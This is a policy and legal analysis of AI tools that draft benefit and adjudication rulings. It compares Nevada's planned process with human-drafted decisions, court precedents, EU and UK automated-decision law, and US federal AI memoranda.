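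The agency should publish the number of drafts, the agreement rate, the catch rate with its range, and the number of correct drafts that referees made wrong. It should report wrongful denials and wrongful awards separately and state which version of the tool produced the drafts. It should also publish the error rate for rulings that referees wrote without AI. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had already granted default judgment and found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented any judgment. Another 10 percent should have led to smaller judgments, and 32 percent needed amendment before judgment. If unaided referees make mistakes at similar rates, a drafting tool could be an improvement even if some errors remained in signed rulings.

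## Rulings written by staff and from templates before AI

Auditors who compare AI-drafted rulings with rulings made without AI should not assume that adjudicators wrote the latter themselves. At the US Social Security Administration, staff draft disability decisions for judges to sign. Trial judges also sign findings written by the winning side's lawyers. *Unoriginal Sin* (2025), a law review article, calls this practice widespread.

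An agency could cite this history to argue that a referee who signs a model's text is doing nothing new. Whether that is right depends largely on whether the adjudicator decides the case before drafting begins.

### From the judge's instructions to the signature

Suppose a former warehouse worker with a back injury testifies at a disability hearing that she cannot sit for more than 20 minutes. Federal regulations require the judge to issue a written decision with findings of fact and reasons (reproduced in FindLaw, 2025), but the judge does not have to draft it. After deciding the case, the judge sends instructions to a decision writer, who may be a paralegal, an attorney or another member of the hearing staff, according to the Social Security Administration's *Decision Writing Instructions* (2019).

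The Social Security Administration's current *Decision Writing Instructions* (2026) require the judge to analyze the evidence and make the findings herself, without delegating either task to the writer. Her instructions to the writer must give the outcome, the step of the disability test at which she allows or denies the claim, and her findings at each applicable step. For the warehouse worker, the judge must specify what the worker can still do, including how long she can sit, and the evidence for it. The judge must also assess whether the worker's account of her pain is consistent. If an expert testified about jobs the worker could do, the judge must name the jobs and cannot simply tell the writer to listen to the testimony.

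The judge sends her conclusions to a staff writer, who drafts the decision, and the judge then edits and signs it. The Social Security Administration's *Writing the Decision* (2017) requires the judge to proofread the dates, citations and other information carefully. She can also check the draft against the conclusions she sent. A referee who opens an AI draft before deciding can check it only against the record and her memory of the hearing.

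This division of labor long predates language models. The Social Security Administration's *Instructions to Decision Writers* (2005) required judges to explain how they resolved each issue and to pass on any comments about credibility.

Some judges probably do less than the manual requires. The manual lists faults to avoid, such as leaving out a required step or explaining too little of a finding, and the agency would have little reason to list them if they never occurred. A writer given incomplete instructions has to supply some of the reasoning. The judge then first reads that reasoning in the draft, which is closer to what a Nevada referee would do.

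### When the deciding judge is away

Social Security has also let one judge sign a decision that another judge made. The Social Security Administration's August 2025 bulletin *Administrative Law Judge Unavailable to Issue Decision* let an absent judge authorize the chief judge of the hearing office to sign fully favorable decisions and dismissals. The authorization had to be in writing, and the chief judge was to check that the draft matched the absent judge's instructions. The bulletin had a retention date of February 25, 2026, so it may have lapsed.

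According to a copy in the law firm Greeman Toomey's *Administrative Law Judge Conducts Hearing but Is Unavailable to Issue Decision*, an earlier, stricter rule let the chief judge sign a final draft that the absent judge had already approved. The 2025 procedure also covered cases still being edited, so a judge who had not held the hearing could sign a decision whose final text the deciding judge had never read.

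The instructions make this easier to defend because they set out the decision before anyone writes it up. If a model had drafted the ruling from the hearing record alone, a substitute signer would have no earlier decision to check it against. Limiting the practice to favorable decisions also protects claimants, although a dismissal can end a case without any ruling on whether the claimant is disabled.

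### Templates and boilerplate

Social Security gives judges and decision writers official templates but forbids them to use their own standardized language in the part that explains the findings. Stock wording does little harm in a statement of the law, which is the same for every claimant, but it is more troubling in a finding about a particular person. A sentence such as "the claimant's statements are not entirely consistent with the evidence" could go into almost any denial, and a warehouse worker who reads it cannot learn whether the judge disbelieved what she said about sitting.

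In *Bjornson v. Astrue* (2012), the federal appeals court in Chicago also criticized an official template passage. The passage rejected a claimant's statements to the extent that they conflicted with the judge's assessment of the claimant's ability to work. The court considered this backwards, because that assessment often depends on whether the judge believes the claimant.

The Social Security Administration does not appear to publish figures on how often boilerplate leads a court or its own appeals staff to send a case back. Such figures would be hard to interpret, because a reviewer may object to the missing explanation rather than to the stock phrase used in its place.

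Language models could make empty reasoning harder to spot. A reviewer who sees the same paragraph in 50 denials has reason to suspect that nobody thought about the individual claims. A model can mention the warehouse worker's back and her 20-minute limit in wording unique to her case, even if no person has weighed her testimony.

### The Morgan cases

The best-known US rulings on whether an official must consider the evidence personally came from a dispute over livestock fees. In 1933, the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum rates for agencies that bought and sold animals at the Kansas City Stock Yards. The agencies sued, alleging that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew the case only from talking to employees. The trial court struck out these allegations, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that the agencies were entitled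 to prove them.

Lawyers remember the 1936 ruling for the sentence "The one who decides must hear." An examiner could take the testimony, and subordinates could sift and analyze it, but the Secretary had to consider the evidence and arguments himself. In his order, he said he had given the entire record "careful consideration." The Court did not treat this as proof, because that would let an agency meet the legal requirement "by mere assertion." A statement in an AI-drafted ruling that the referee has reviewed the whole record would be equally weak evidence.

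The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether the Secretary could hand an entire case to an assistant, but if the Secretary could, the assistant would also have to make the order. The ruling interpreted a statute that required a "full hearing," so it does not automatically govern a state unemployment appeal.

When the case went back to the trial court, the Secretary testified that he had sampled the record's testimony, about 10,000 pages, "to get its drift." He had also read the agencies' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument, and had discussed the proposed findings with staff. He then signed the 180 findings the staff had written, changing only some of the rates. He said the order represented his "own independent reactions" to their findings.

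In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an order by the Secretary of Agriculture because the staff who wrote his findings had also prosecuted the case, and the market agencies had no chance to see or answer the findings before he adopted them. The Court called this the "vital defect," though it was willing to assume that the Secretary had understood the evidence well enough. When it refused a rehearing five weeks later, the Court added that he had not made the necessary findings from his own consideration of the evidence.

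If the fault was the prosecutors' hidden role, a neutral drafter may be acceptable. But if the fault was that the Secretary relied on findings he had not worked out himself, a referee who merely reacts to an AI draft has the same problem.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morgan* (1941) concerned a later order in the same dispute. The agencies' lawyers had questioned the Secretary in court about how he studied the record and consulted his subordinates. The justices held that he should never have had to answer, because similar questioning of a judge would destroy judicial responsibility.

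The 1936 and 1941 rulings together require the official to consider the evidence but generally prevent the people affected from questioning the official to find out whether that happened. A worker who suspects that her referee signed an AI draft unread would probably face the same obstacle. She might instead ask for the software's log of what the referee opened. The agency could object that this amounts to the same inquiry, and she could answer that a log records actions rather than thoughts. The 1941 ruling concerned testimony, so it does not settle whether she could obtain the log.

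### Findings from the winning side's lawyers

In 1975, Bessemer City in North Carolina turned down Phyllis Anderson, a 39-year-old teacher, for a job as recreation director and chose a younger man. A federal trial judge found that the city had discriminated against her because she was a woman. The judge explained this conclusion in a short memorandum and asked Anderson's lawyers to expand it into detailed findings. After the city objected, the judge issued findings that differed considerably from the lawyers' version.

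In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), an appeals court had scrutinized a judge's findings more closely because of how the judge had prepared them, and reversed. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach. It held that even findings a judge adopts word for word are the court's own, and that an appeals court may overturn them only if they are clearly erroneous. The case is the strongest authority for the view that signing a text makes it the signer's own.

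But the Court also criticized judges who copy findings verbatim, particularly conclusions without citations to the record. It noted that this judge had supplied the framework and had not "uncritically accepted" text prepared without guidance, so it did not have to decide a case in which the drafter had supplied the conclusions as well as the wording.

Under *Anderson*, which governs federal trial courts, an appeals court can almost never call an adopted finding clearly erroneous if it rests on the judge's decision to believe one of two witnesses who both gave plausible accounts. If courts extended the same protection to AI drafts, it would cover the sentence "the employer's witness was more credible" even if the model had written it before the referee compared the two witnesses.

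Other cases collected in LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015) set limits on copying. In *Clifford v. Klein* (1983), a Maine judge asked the winning side's lawyers for findings without telling them why they had won. The evidence was long and partly conflicting, so the state's high court doubted that the lawyers could have worked out the judge's reasons, and it vacated the judgment. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), a federal appeals court refused to extend *Anderson* to a judge who had copied nearly all of one side's proposed opinion. The court held that an opinion should show the parties that the judge worked through their arguments.

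Nevada has been more tolerant. In *Foster v. Bank of America* (1961), its Supreme Court accepted that the state's court rules allowed one side to draft findings without the other's involvement, because the losing side could ask the judge to amend them afterward.

In *Andre v. Bendix Corp.* (1985), the trial judge copied about 54 of the 55 pages of a party's brief, including its typographical errors, and made changes in about 94 places. The changes convinced the appeals court that the judge had read the brief, but the court still considered the resulting findings inadequate. It could reach that view without questioning the judge because it had both texts. A claimant who never sees the AI draft cannot make the same comparison, which is another reason for agencies to keep drafts and disclose them on appeal.

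### The order of work in Shenzhen

Courts in Shenzhen, China, have followed much the same order with a language model as Social Security does with its writers. Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, report that the judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning for it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment. They expect this order to last however much the technology improves, because judges remain accountable for the result. Nevada is a counterexample, because its tool proposes an outcome before referees decide, even though they will also be accountable for their rulings.

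Deciding first also carries a risk. Liu and Li argue that a model which supplies reasons for a judge's initial view may strengthen that view even when it is wrong, though their experiment with judges produced mixed evidence. A referee in the absence case might lean towards denial until she tries to explain why she disbelieves the worker's testimony about Denise. If a model writes a fluent explanation for her, she may never notice how weak her reasons were. The Massachusetts high court held in *Cormier v. Carty* (1980), another case in LLRX's collection, that judges make better decisions when they state their reasons as they decide.

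Some Shenzhen judges may now see AI output before they decide. Newsgd, a local news site, reports that judges make decisions "based on AI-generated materials and documents." The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) mentions a system that draws on more than 103,000 registered artworks to help judges with questions of ownership and originality. Such an analysis could influence the initial decision even if the model writes the reasoning later.

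Shenzhen's judges also have little time for each case. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports that they handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, about three per working day and 50 percent more than in 2024. The court credits the AI system for the increase, and the system will expand to dozens more cities. The caseload figures do not show how much of the increase came from the system or how carefully judges revised the model's reasoning.

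Zhao Juhua, president of the Shenzhen court, told Newsgd that the judge makes the ruling and bears responsibility for it. Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) reports that Zhang Jun, the country's top judge, wants AI to keep an "assistive" role. Neither statement requires the judge to decide before seeing the AI's output. The Decoder, citing the South China Morning Post, has described a different practice in China, in which judges must consult an AI system before sentencing and explain in writing if they reject its advice. This practice puts the AI's recommendation first and makes disagreeing with it more work, as Nevada's planned investigations would.

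### How far the comparison holds

Supporters of AI drafting are right that the signer need not write every sentence. Human drafters also make mistakes, and the adjudicator is responsible for the ruling regardless of who drafts it. In one respect, a model may be a better drafter than the lawyers in *Anderson*, because it has no client and gains nothing by exaggerating. But the Nevada department that runs the drafting tool also made the determination under appeal, so a worker may reasonably want to know how the department adjusted the tool.

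The comparison is weakest on timing, because Nevada's model drafts the ruling before the referee has decided the appeal. A judge can also ask a human writer why a sentence is in the draft, whereas a model's answer to that question is newly generated text that may not describe how it produced the sentence.

Human writers may also know how a judge usually thinks, though this advantage is easy to exaggerate. Social Security requires instructions that writers in any office can follow, which suggests that a writer may not know the judge. Complete instructions matter more than knowing the judge, and an agency could also give them to a model.

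The agency's best precedent for a draft written before the decision is probably the examiner's report. In the *Morgan* cases, the Court approved of having the examiner who took the evidence write a report, which the parties could contest before the Secretary decided. Like Nevada's draft, such a report can propose findings to an official who has not yet reached any. But the examiner was at the hearing, while Nevada's model works from a transcript, and published accounts of Nevada's process do not mention showing the draft to either side. If the worker in the absence case saw the draft before the referee ruled, she could point out that it omitted Denise.

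None of these rulings involved AI, so the table shows only how far their reasoning, or Social Security's practice, might extend to it.

| Use of AI | Closest precedent | How far it extends |
|---|---|---|
| The referee decides and supplies findings and reasons, and the model writes them up | Social Security's decision writers; *Anderson* | Most of the way, if the referee checks the draft |
| The referee supplies only the outcome, and the model finds reasons | *Clifford v. Klein* | Counts against this use when the evidence conflicts |
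| The model sorts or summarizes evidence before the referee decides | *Morgan* (1936), on subordinates who sift evidence | Part of the way, since the referee must still consider the evidence |
| The model proposes a ruling, and both parties respond before the referee decides | The examiner's report in *Morgan* | Part of the way, since the model did not attend the hearing |
| The model proposes a ruling that the parties do not see, and the referee edits and signs it | No close match | Not covered |

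Nevada's planned process belongs in the last row. That does not make it unlawful, and newer laws on automated decisions have their own tests. But the department cannot justify the process just because judges have long signed other people's drafts. The department could move it to the first row by having referees enter their findings and reasons before the tool writes anything, though referees would then have to do the hardest part of the ruling themselves.

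## Legal tests of whether a human made the decision

The US cases on who must decide concern human drafters, but data protection laws in the EU and UK cover automated decisions. These laws give people extra rights when software decides alone, so a court or regulator may have to determine whether the official who signed a ruling really took part in the decision. Colombia's Constitutional Court faced a similar question about a judge who used ChatGPT. None of this law binds Nevada, but it suggests how a referee would have to handle an AI draft to count as the decision-maker.

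### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A denial of unemployment benefits has such effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it, or legislation authorizes it with suitable safeguards. A benefit agency would most likely rely on legislation.

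The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered the rule's scope in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

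The CJEU held that producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22 if lenders drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases." The CJEU was also concerned that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

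The ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders behaved, as Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out. The same score might be only advice in a market where lenders often ignored it.

### Whether an AI draft falls under the ruling

Suppose a European agency used Nevada's tool, and the AI draft in the absence case recommended denying benefits. The worker could argue that the draft was the decision, because software produced it and it assessed her conduct and her reliability as a witness. She could add that if referees signed nearly every denial the tool drafted, the draft had much the same effect as a low credit score, and that it also supplied the reasons, which a score does not.

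The agency could answer that SCHUFA involved three parties, and that the court relied on this when it described the gap in protection. Here, one agency runs the tool and issues the ruling. If the referee contributes nothing, the signed ruling is already a solely automated decision, and the worker can demand an explanation from the agency. The draft doesn't have to count as a separate decision for her to be protected. The agency could also say that its referees heard the witnesses and agree with most drafts because most drafts are right.

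The agency has the better argument about the three parties, but it gains little from it, because the dispute then becomes whether a referee who signs a draft has made the decision. Either way, someone has to find out how much the drafts influence the referees. On that point, the CJEU accepted evidence that refusals followed low scores, and it did not ask whether banks would have refused the same people anyway. An agency whose referees sign 97 percent of drafted denials therefore can't assume that Article 22 does not apply. Its best defense would be an experiment showing that referees who never see a draft reach the same results.

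If Article 22 applied, the agency would need legislation authorizing the practice. Claimants would have at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data, which is central to disability claims.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision." According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the change took effect on February 5, 2026, and replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive system. An organization can now make many significant decisions automatically, but it must tell the people affected and let them make representations,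 contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for health data and other sensitive information.

For the intelligence services, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has a weaker test than "meaningful" human involvement. Under that test, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A referee who could have read the draft but didn't has had that opportunity, even though she has not been meaningfully involved.

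The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out what the ordinary test requires in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). ADM stands for automated decision-making. The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
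- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take account of the relevant data

Reviewers should apply these criteria to every decision rather than spot-check, because the decisions nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement. By that standard, the governance committee Nevada described would not count as human involvement in any particular ruling. The organization must also complete the review before applying the decision to the person, and should record how the human took part.

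The ICO published this version of the guidance for consultation on March 31, 2026, and it was still a draft in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The guidance will inform a statutory code that courts must take into account. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on which cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A government could use that power to set a demanding standard for benefit decisions or to declare a brief review sufficient.

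### A Colombian judge's questions to ChatGPT

In Colombia, a mother sued a health insurer that had not exempted her autistic son from fees or agreed to pay for his transport to therapy. She won, and in January 2023 an appeal judge upheld the ruling in a judgment that included answers from ChatGPT. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) then considered whether a judge or an AI system had decided the appeal.

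The Constitutional Court concluded that the judge had made the decision. The written judgment first stated the judge's position, then identified the constitutional provisions and a precedent with matching facts, and concluded that the fees were a barrier to the boy's care. The judge only then put questions to ChatGPT and copied out its answers. Because the decision came first, the court found no violation of due process. It found that the judge had not fully met the principles of transparency and responsibility, even though the judgment openly quoted ChatGPT. The judge had protected the family's privacy by entering no personal data.

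The court also set out 12 principles for the judiciary, including human control, verification and a ban on substituting AI for human reasoning. It ordered the national judicial council, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, to publish guidance within four months. In September 2024, the council used *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024) to notify judicial staff across the country of the ruling.

The order in which the judge worked was decisive, but the court inferred it from the order of the judgment's text. A judge could consult ChatGPT first and still write a judgment that begins with the law. The inference would be even weaker for an AI draft, because a model can set out findings, reasons and conclusion in the proper order before any human has made a decision. A time-stamped record of the referee's own findings would be better evidence, but Nevada's planned process would not produce one.

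### The AI Act's duties apply whoever decides

The EU's AI Act classifies these systems by their intended use rather than by who made the decision. High-risk systems include those intended to help public authorities evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce or revoke them. Providers and users of high-risk systems have duties in areas such as risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*.

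Adding a human signer does not take a system off the EU AI Act's high-risk list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify as high-risk a system that analyzes whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefits and makes a recommendation to a case handler. That example is very close to Nevada's tool. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

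Some narrower tools can qualify for an exemption:

| Tool | Likely status under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Recommends granting or denying unemployment benefits | High-risk |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim | High-risk |
| Lists general legal provisions without analyzing the claim | Exempt as preparatory |
| Summarizes a conversation the case handler attended and can check | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
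| Makes a human's finished text clearer without changing the result | Exempt as an improvement to completed work |

An agency could not avoid the duties by splitting Nevada's tool into a transcriber, a search program and a drafter. The European Commission would assess them together if their joint output materially influenced the decision. But an agency that had referees write their rulings first, and used a model only to polish them, might qualify for the exemption. It is less clear whether the exemption would apply if the referee entered brief findings and the model wrote the reasons.

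These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for this group of systems. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design stays the same. A benefit agency that introduced a drafting tool shortly before December 2, 2027 and did not significantly change its design could use it for more than two and a half years before the duties applied.

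### Five elements and three referees

The tests for human involvement share five elements, although no single law lists them in this form. Authority to differ and competence come almost directly from the ICO's criteria. Access to the record follows from the criterion that the reviewer consider the relevant data. Time is partly an inference, because the ICO specifies when the review must happen but not how long it should take, and a referee cannot consider five hours of testimony in five minutes.

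The most important factor is whether a human actually exercised judgment. The CJEU looked at what lenders did with the score, regardless of whether they were formally free to ignore it. The Colombian court checked whether the judge had completed the reasoning before using ChatGPT.

Suppose three referees each hold the hearing in the absence case and later receive the same AI draft, which denies benefits and omits the testimony about Denise. The first signs it without reading it. The second reads it carefully but looks at nothing else. The third listens to the recording, believes the worker, rewrites the finding about the calls and awards benefits.

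| Element | Signs unread | Reads only the draft | Checks the audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to differ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Competence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access to the record | Available but unused | Available but unused | Used |
| Time | Seconds | Enough to read the draft | Enough to replay the testimony |
| Exercise of judgment | None | Depends on her memory of the hearing | Yes |

A referee who signs an AI-drafted ruling without reading it is not the decision-maker under the UK or EU test, even if she ran the hearing and questioned both witnesses. The ICO says a decision can remain solely automated when a human only supplies the data. Questioning witnesses takes far more skill than entering data, but it does not settle which witness to believe. In the UK, her ruling would not be unlawful for this reason alone, but the agency would owe the worker the safeguards for automated decisions.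 In the EU, the agency would need one of the exceptions in Article 22.

The referee who reads only the draft is the hardest to classify because the answer depends on how well she remembers the hearing, which her behavior on screen may not show. If she remembers it well and compares the draft with it, she may well be exercising judgment, even if she misses the omission. If she remembers little, she is checking only whether the draft is internally coherent, and would probably fail the ICO's criterion on relevant data.

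The referee who checks the audio clearly decides whether the worker called. She would also have decided it if she had listened, disbelieved the worker and left the denial unchanged. One of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement is a manager who reviews clocking-in data and then warns an employee for lateness, as the data suggested. Changing a draft is good evidence of judgment, but the tests do not require it. Correcting one finding also does not prove that the referee considered the rest of the ruling, such as whether the absences were excessive in themselves.

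### The objection that these tests reward paperwork

An agency can produce documents for most of the five elements without changing how referees work. It can adopt a policy that referees may reject any draft, give them a short course on the tool, link each draft to the recording, and add a box saying "I have reviewed the record" that all three referees could tick.

Some evidence for this worry comes from recruitment. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* reports that many organizations claimed to have human review, which would exempt them from the UK's restrictions, but that the review was often inconsistent or superficial. Applicants did not know that software was making some of the decisions. A benefit claimant could be in the same position, because the UK safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions and the agency is the first to judge whether its rulings are solely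 automated. If it wrongly classifies them as human decisions, the claimant may never learn that she had a right to ask for a human.

The legal standard is human involvement, and paperwork is only evidence of it. A regulator does not have to accept a ticked box when the software's log shows that a referee had the draft open for eight seconds. The ICO insists on involvement in every decision, so a good policy cannot make up for a ruling the referee did not read. Records can also help claimants, who would otherwise have only the referee's word.

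This reply works only if someone outside the agency examines the records and compares them with evidence that referees exercise judgment, such as whether they correct drafts that contain known errors. Referees can also have less authority in practice than on paper, for example if investigations like those Nevada plans make them reluctant to change a draft.

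## US federal rules for AI used in benefit decisions

Under US federal policy, whether an AI tool needs extra safeguards depends on how much a decision relies on its output, so a tool can need them even if an official reviews everything it produces. Under the UK and EU tests, an agency avoids the rules on automated decisions if a human really makes the decision. The US policy covers federal agencies such as Social Security and Veterans Affairs. It doesn't cover Nevada's tool, which has to meet a looser set of state policies, federal staffing rules and constitutional requirements.

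### From "rights-impacting" to "high-impact"

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets federal policy on agencies' use of AI in memoranda to agency heads. Its March 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, created two labels for riskier uses of AI, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting." The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* (2025) explains that certain listed uses were presumed to fall under a label. A benefits tool was rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision that significantly affected someone's access to critical government services.

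The Trump administration replaced this memorandum on April 3, 2025 with OMB's M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which merged the two labels into one, "high-impact." The definition still depends on whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
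|---|---|---|
| Label | Rights-impacting or safety-impacting | High-impact |
| When a listed use gets the label by presumption | AI controls or significantly influences the decision | AI output is a principal basis for the decision |
| Testing and impact assessment before use | Required | Required |
| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Required | Not among the required practices |
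| Choosing a human instead | Required where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

The change to the presumption matters more for drafting tools than the new name does. A full draft ruling very probably "significantly influences" the official who edits it, but an agency can more easily deny that the draft is a principal basis for the decision. Claimants also lost the right to learn that AI had contributed to a denial, and the lack of this notice is one of the complaints about Nevada's tool.

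M-25-21 appears to still be in force as of December 2026. On September 29, President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Dickey's *AI by any other name?* points out that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The Social Security Administration's *Super intelligence at Social Security* uses the new term but still cites M-25-21 as the source of the agency's duties.

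### Seven practices for a drafting tool

M-25-21 lists the adjudication of requests for critical federal benefits among the uses presumed to be high-impact. If Social Security adopted a tool like Nevada's for disability rulings and that label applied, the agency would have to follow seven minimum practices.

Before judges used the tool, the agency would have to test it under conditions that reflect its expected use. The agency would have to do this even if the vendor refused to share the model, because it could give the tool sample cases and examine its drafts. The agency would also have to write an impact assessment that compares the tool with the existing process, in which staff draft the decisions. An employee who had not helped develop the tool would review the assessment, and an official would sign to accept the risk.

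Once judges were using the tool, the agency would have to monitor its performance, train the judges to interpret its output, and provide suitable human oversight. The agency would also have to give claimants timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate, and give users and the public a way to comment on the tool.

These practices give the agency a lot of discretion. M-25-21 sets no minimum accuracy and does not require agencies to track how often judges correct wrong drafts. The independent reviewer works for the same agency. An existing appeals process can satisfy the remedy requirement, even though claimants who do not know that a model drafted their ruling have no reason to look for the errors such models tend to make.

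A claimant probably could not sue an agency for skipping a test either, because M-25-21 states that it creates no rights for the public. Its main sanction is to make an agency stop using a high-impact tool that does not comply.

In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) criticize the 2024 memorandum for requiring too much before launch. They argue that heavy requirements at that stage may reveal little about how a tool performs on real claims, and may discourage agencies from replacing systems that already work badly. They would put more weight on continuous monitoring. This is a reasonable priority for a drafting tool, since referees may check the hundredth draft less carefully than the first. But tests on closed cases can catch some faults, such as overlooked documents, before they harm anyone.

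### Whether a draft is a "principal basis"

Under M-25-21, an agency can label AI high-impact even when a person oversees the decision. However, a footnote allows AI to play a part in a listed activity without getting the label if its output does not actually serve as a principal basis for the decision. The presumption that AI used in listed activities is high-impact has the same condition, so an agency that shows the output is not a principal basis also avoids the presumption.

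Social Security could argue that the AI draft only saves its judge some writing, because the judge holds the hearing, reads the medical evidence and makes the decision, which must rest on the record.

This argument would apply equally to every AI draft a human signs, however much the draft influenced the result, because rulings always have to rest on the record. If that were enough to avoid the label, the label would hardly ever apply to benefit decisions with human oversight, although M-25-21 expressly provides that it can. The memorandum also refers to "a" principal basis, so a decision could have more than one. A judge could rely on both the medical evidence and the draft's account of it.

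The word "actually" in the footnote makes this a question of fact, which an agency could test by hiding the AI draft from decision-makers in a random half of cases and comparing the results. If seeing the draft changed the result in 12 of every 100 cases, it would be hard to describe the draft as a typing aid. If it changed none, the agency would have good evidence that drafts don't affect outcomes, though they might still shape the findings.

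The argument is much stronger when the judge settles the findings and the outcome before the model writes anything, because the output then follows from the decision. Summaries are an intermediate case, because a judge who reads one in place of a long medical file may base a finding on it, even if it recommends nothing. Veterans Affairs labels its "Summarization of Clinical Data" tool high-impact, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*.

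Many other agencies also cited "principal basis" when they declined to apply the label, according to Valerie Wirtschafter, who studied federal AI use for Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. She called the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it was often hard to tell whether an output was a principal basis. She thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process.

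Friedler's test is easier to apply, but it could also cover a search engine that a judge uses to find a regulation. The 2024 presumption, based on significant influence, suits drafting tools better because it would cover a proposed ruling and leave out most minor aids.

M-25-21 presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is high-impact. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that helps evaluate federal job applicants probably falls outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). A benefits agency that wants to avoid the high-impact label could argue that its tool likewise only supports an adjudicator. The comparison would be weak for a tool that writes the whole decision, including the outcome.

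An agency official who makes this argument must put the determination in writing for the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule it. The agency must also publish a summary of the determination with its reasons.

### Pilots, waivers and the April 2026 deadline

A pilot is exempt from the seven minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it, but the agency must still follow them where practicable. People who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in and out when possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice.

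Vought set no maximum size or length for a pilot. A hearing office could therefore issue several hundred real rulings during a pilot, and a wrongful denial would harm the claimant as much as it would after launch. Ho and colleagues nevertheless support an exemption for small pilots, with monitoring and fallback procedures, because an agency that needs full approval before any trial may never run one. An agency could get much of the same information without that risk by starting with closed cases, as Colorado did.

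The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular tool after finding in writing that following the practice would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." M-25-21 does not define that phrase, so an agency with a large backlog might claim that months of testing would be such an impediment. The agency must report any waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it each year and publish a summary.

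Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document the practices for their high-impact tools or stop using those tools. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around that date and that some removed the high-impact label. An agency might remove the label to correct an earlier mistake or to avoid the work. The published reasons should help outsiders tell which, if those reasons describe how staff use the tool instead of just repeating the words "principal basis."

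### What agencies reported

Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in the 2025 inventory and labeled 445 of them high-impact. Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the high-impact uses. Social Security reported 33 uses, nine of them high-impact, according to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent reconstruction of OMB's file.

High-impact uses made up 12 percent of the total, compared with about 16 percent for the two older labels in 2024. The narrower presumption may explain some of the fall. Some also came from NASA's reported uses rising to 425 from 18 the year before, which NASA told FedScoop was mainly due to a change in what it reported. Without NASA, the high-impact share would have been about 14 percent.

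Agencies classified another 110 uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. That is about one for every four uses they classified as high-impact.

The same file shows how far agencies had got with the required safeguards for the 445 high-impact uses:

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
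| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
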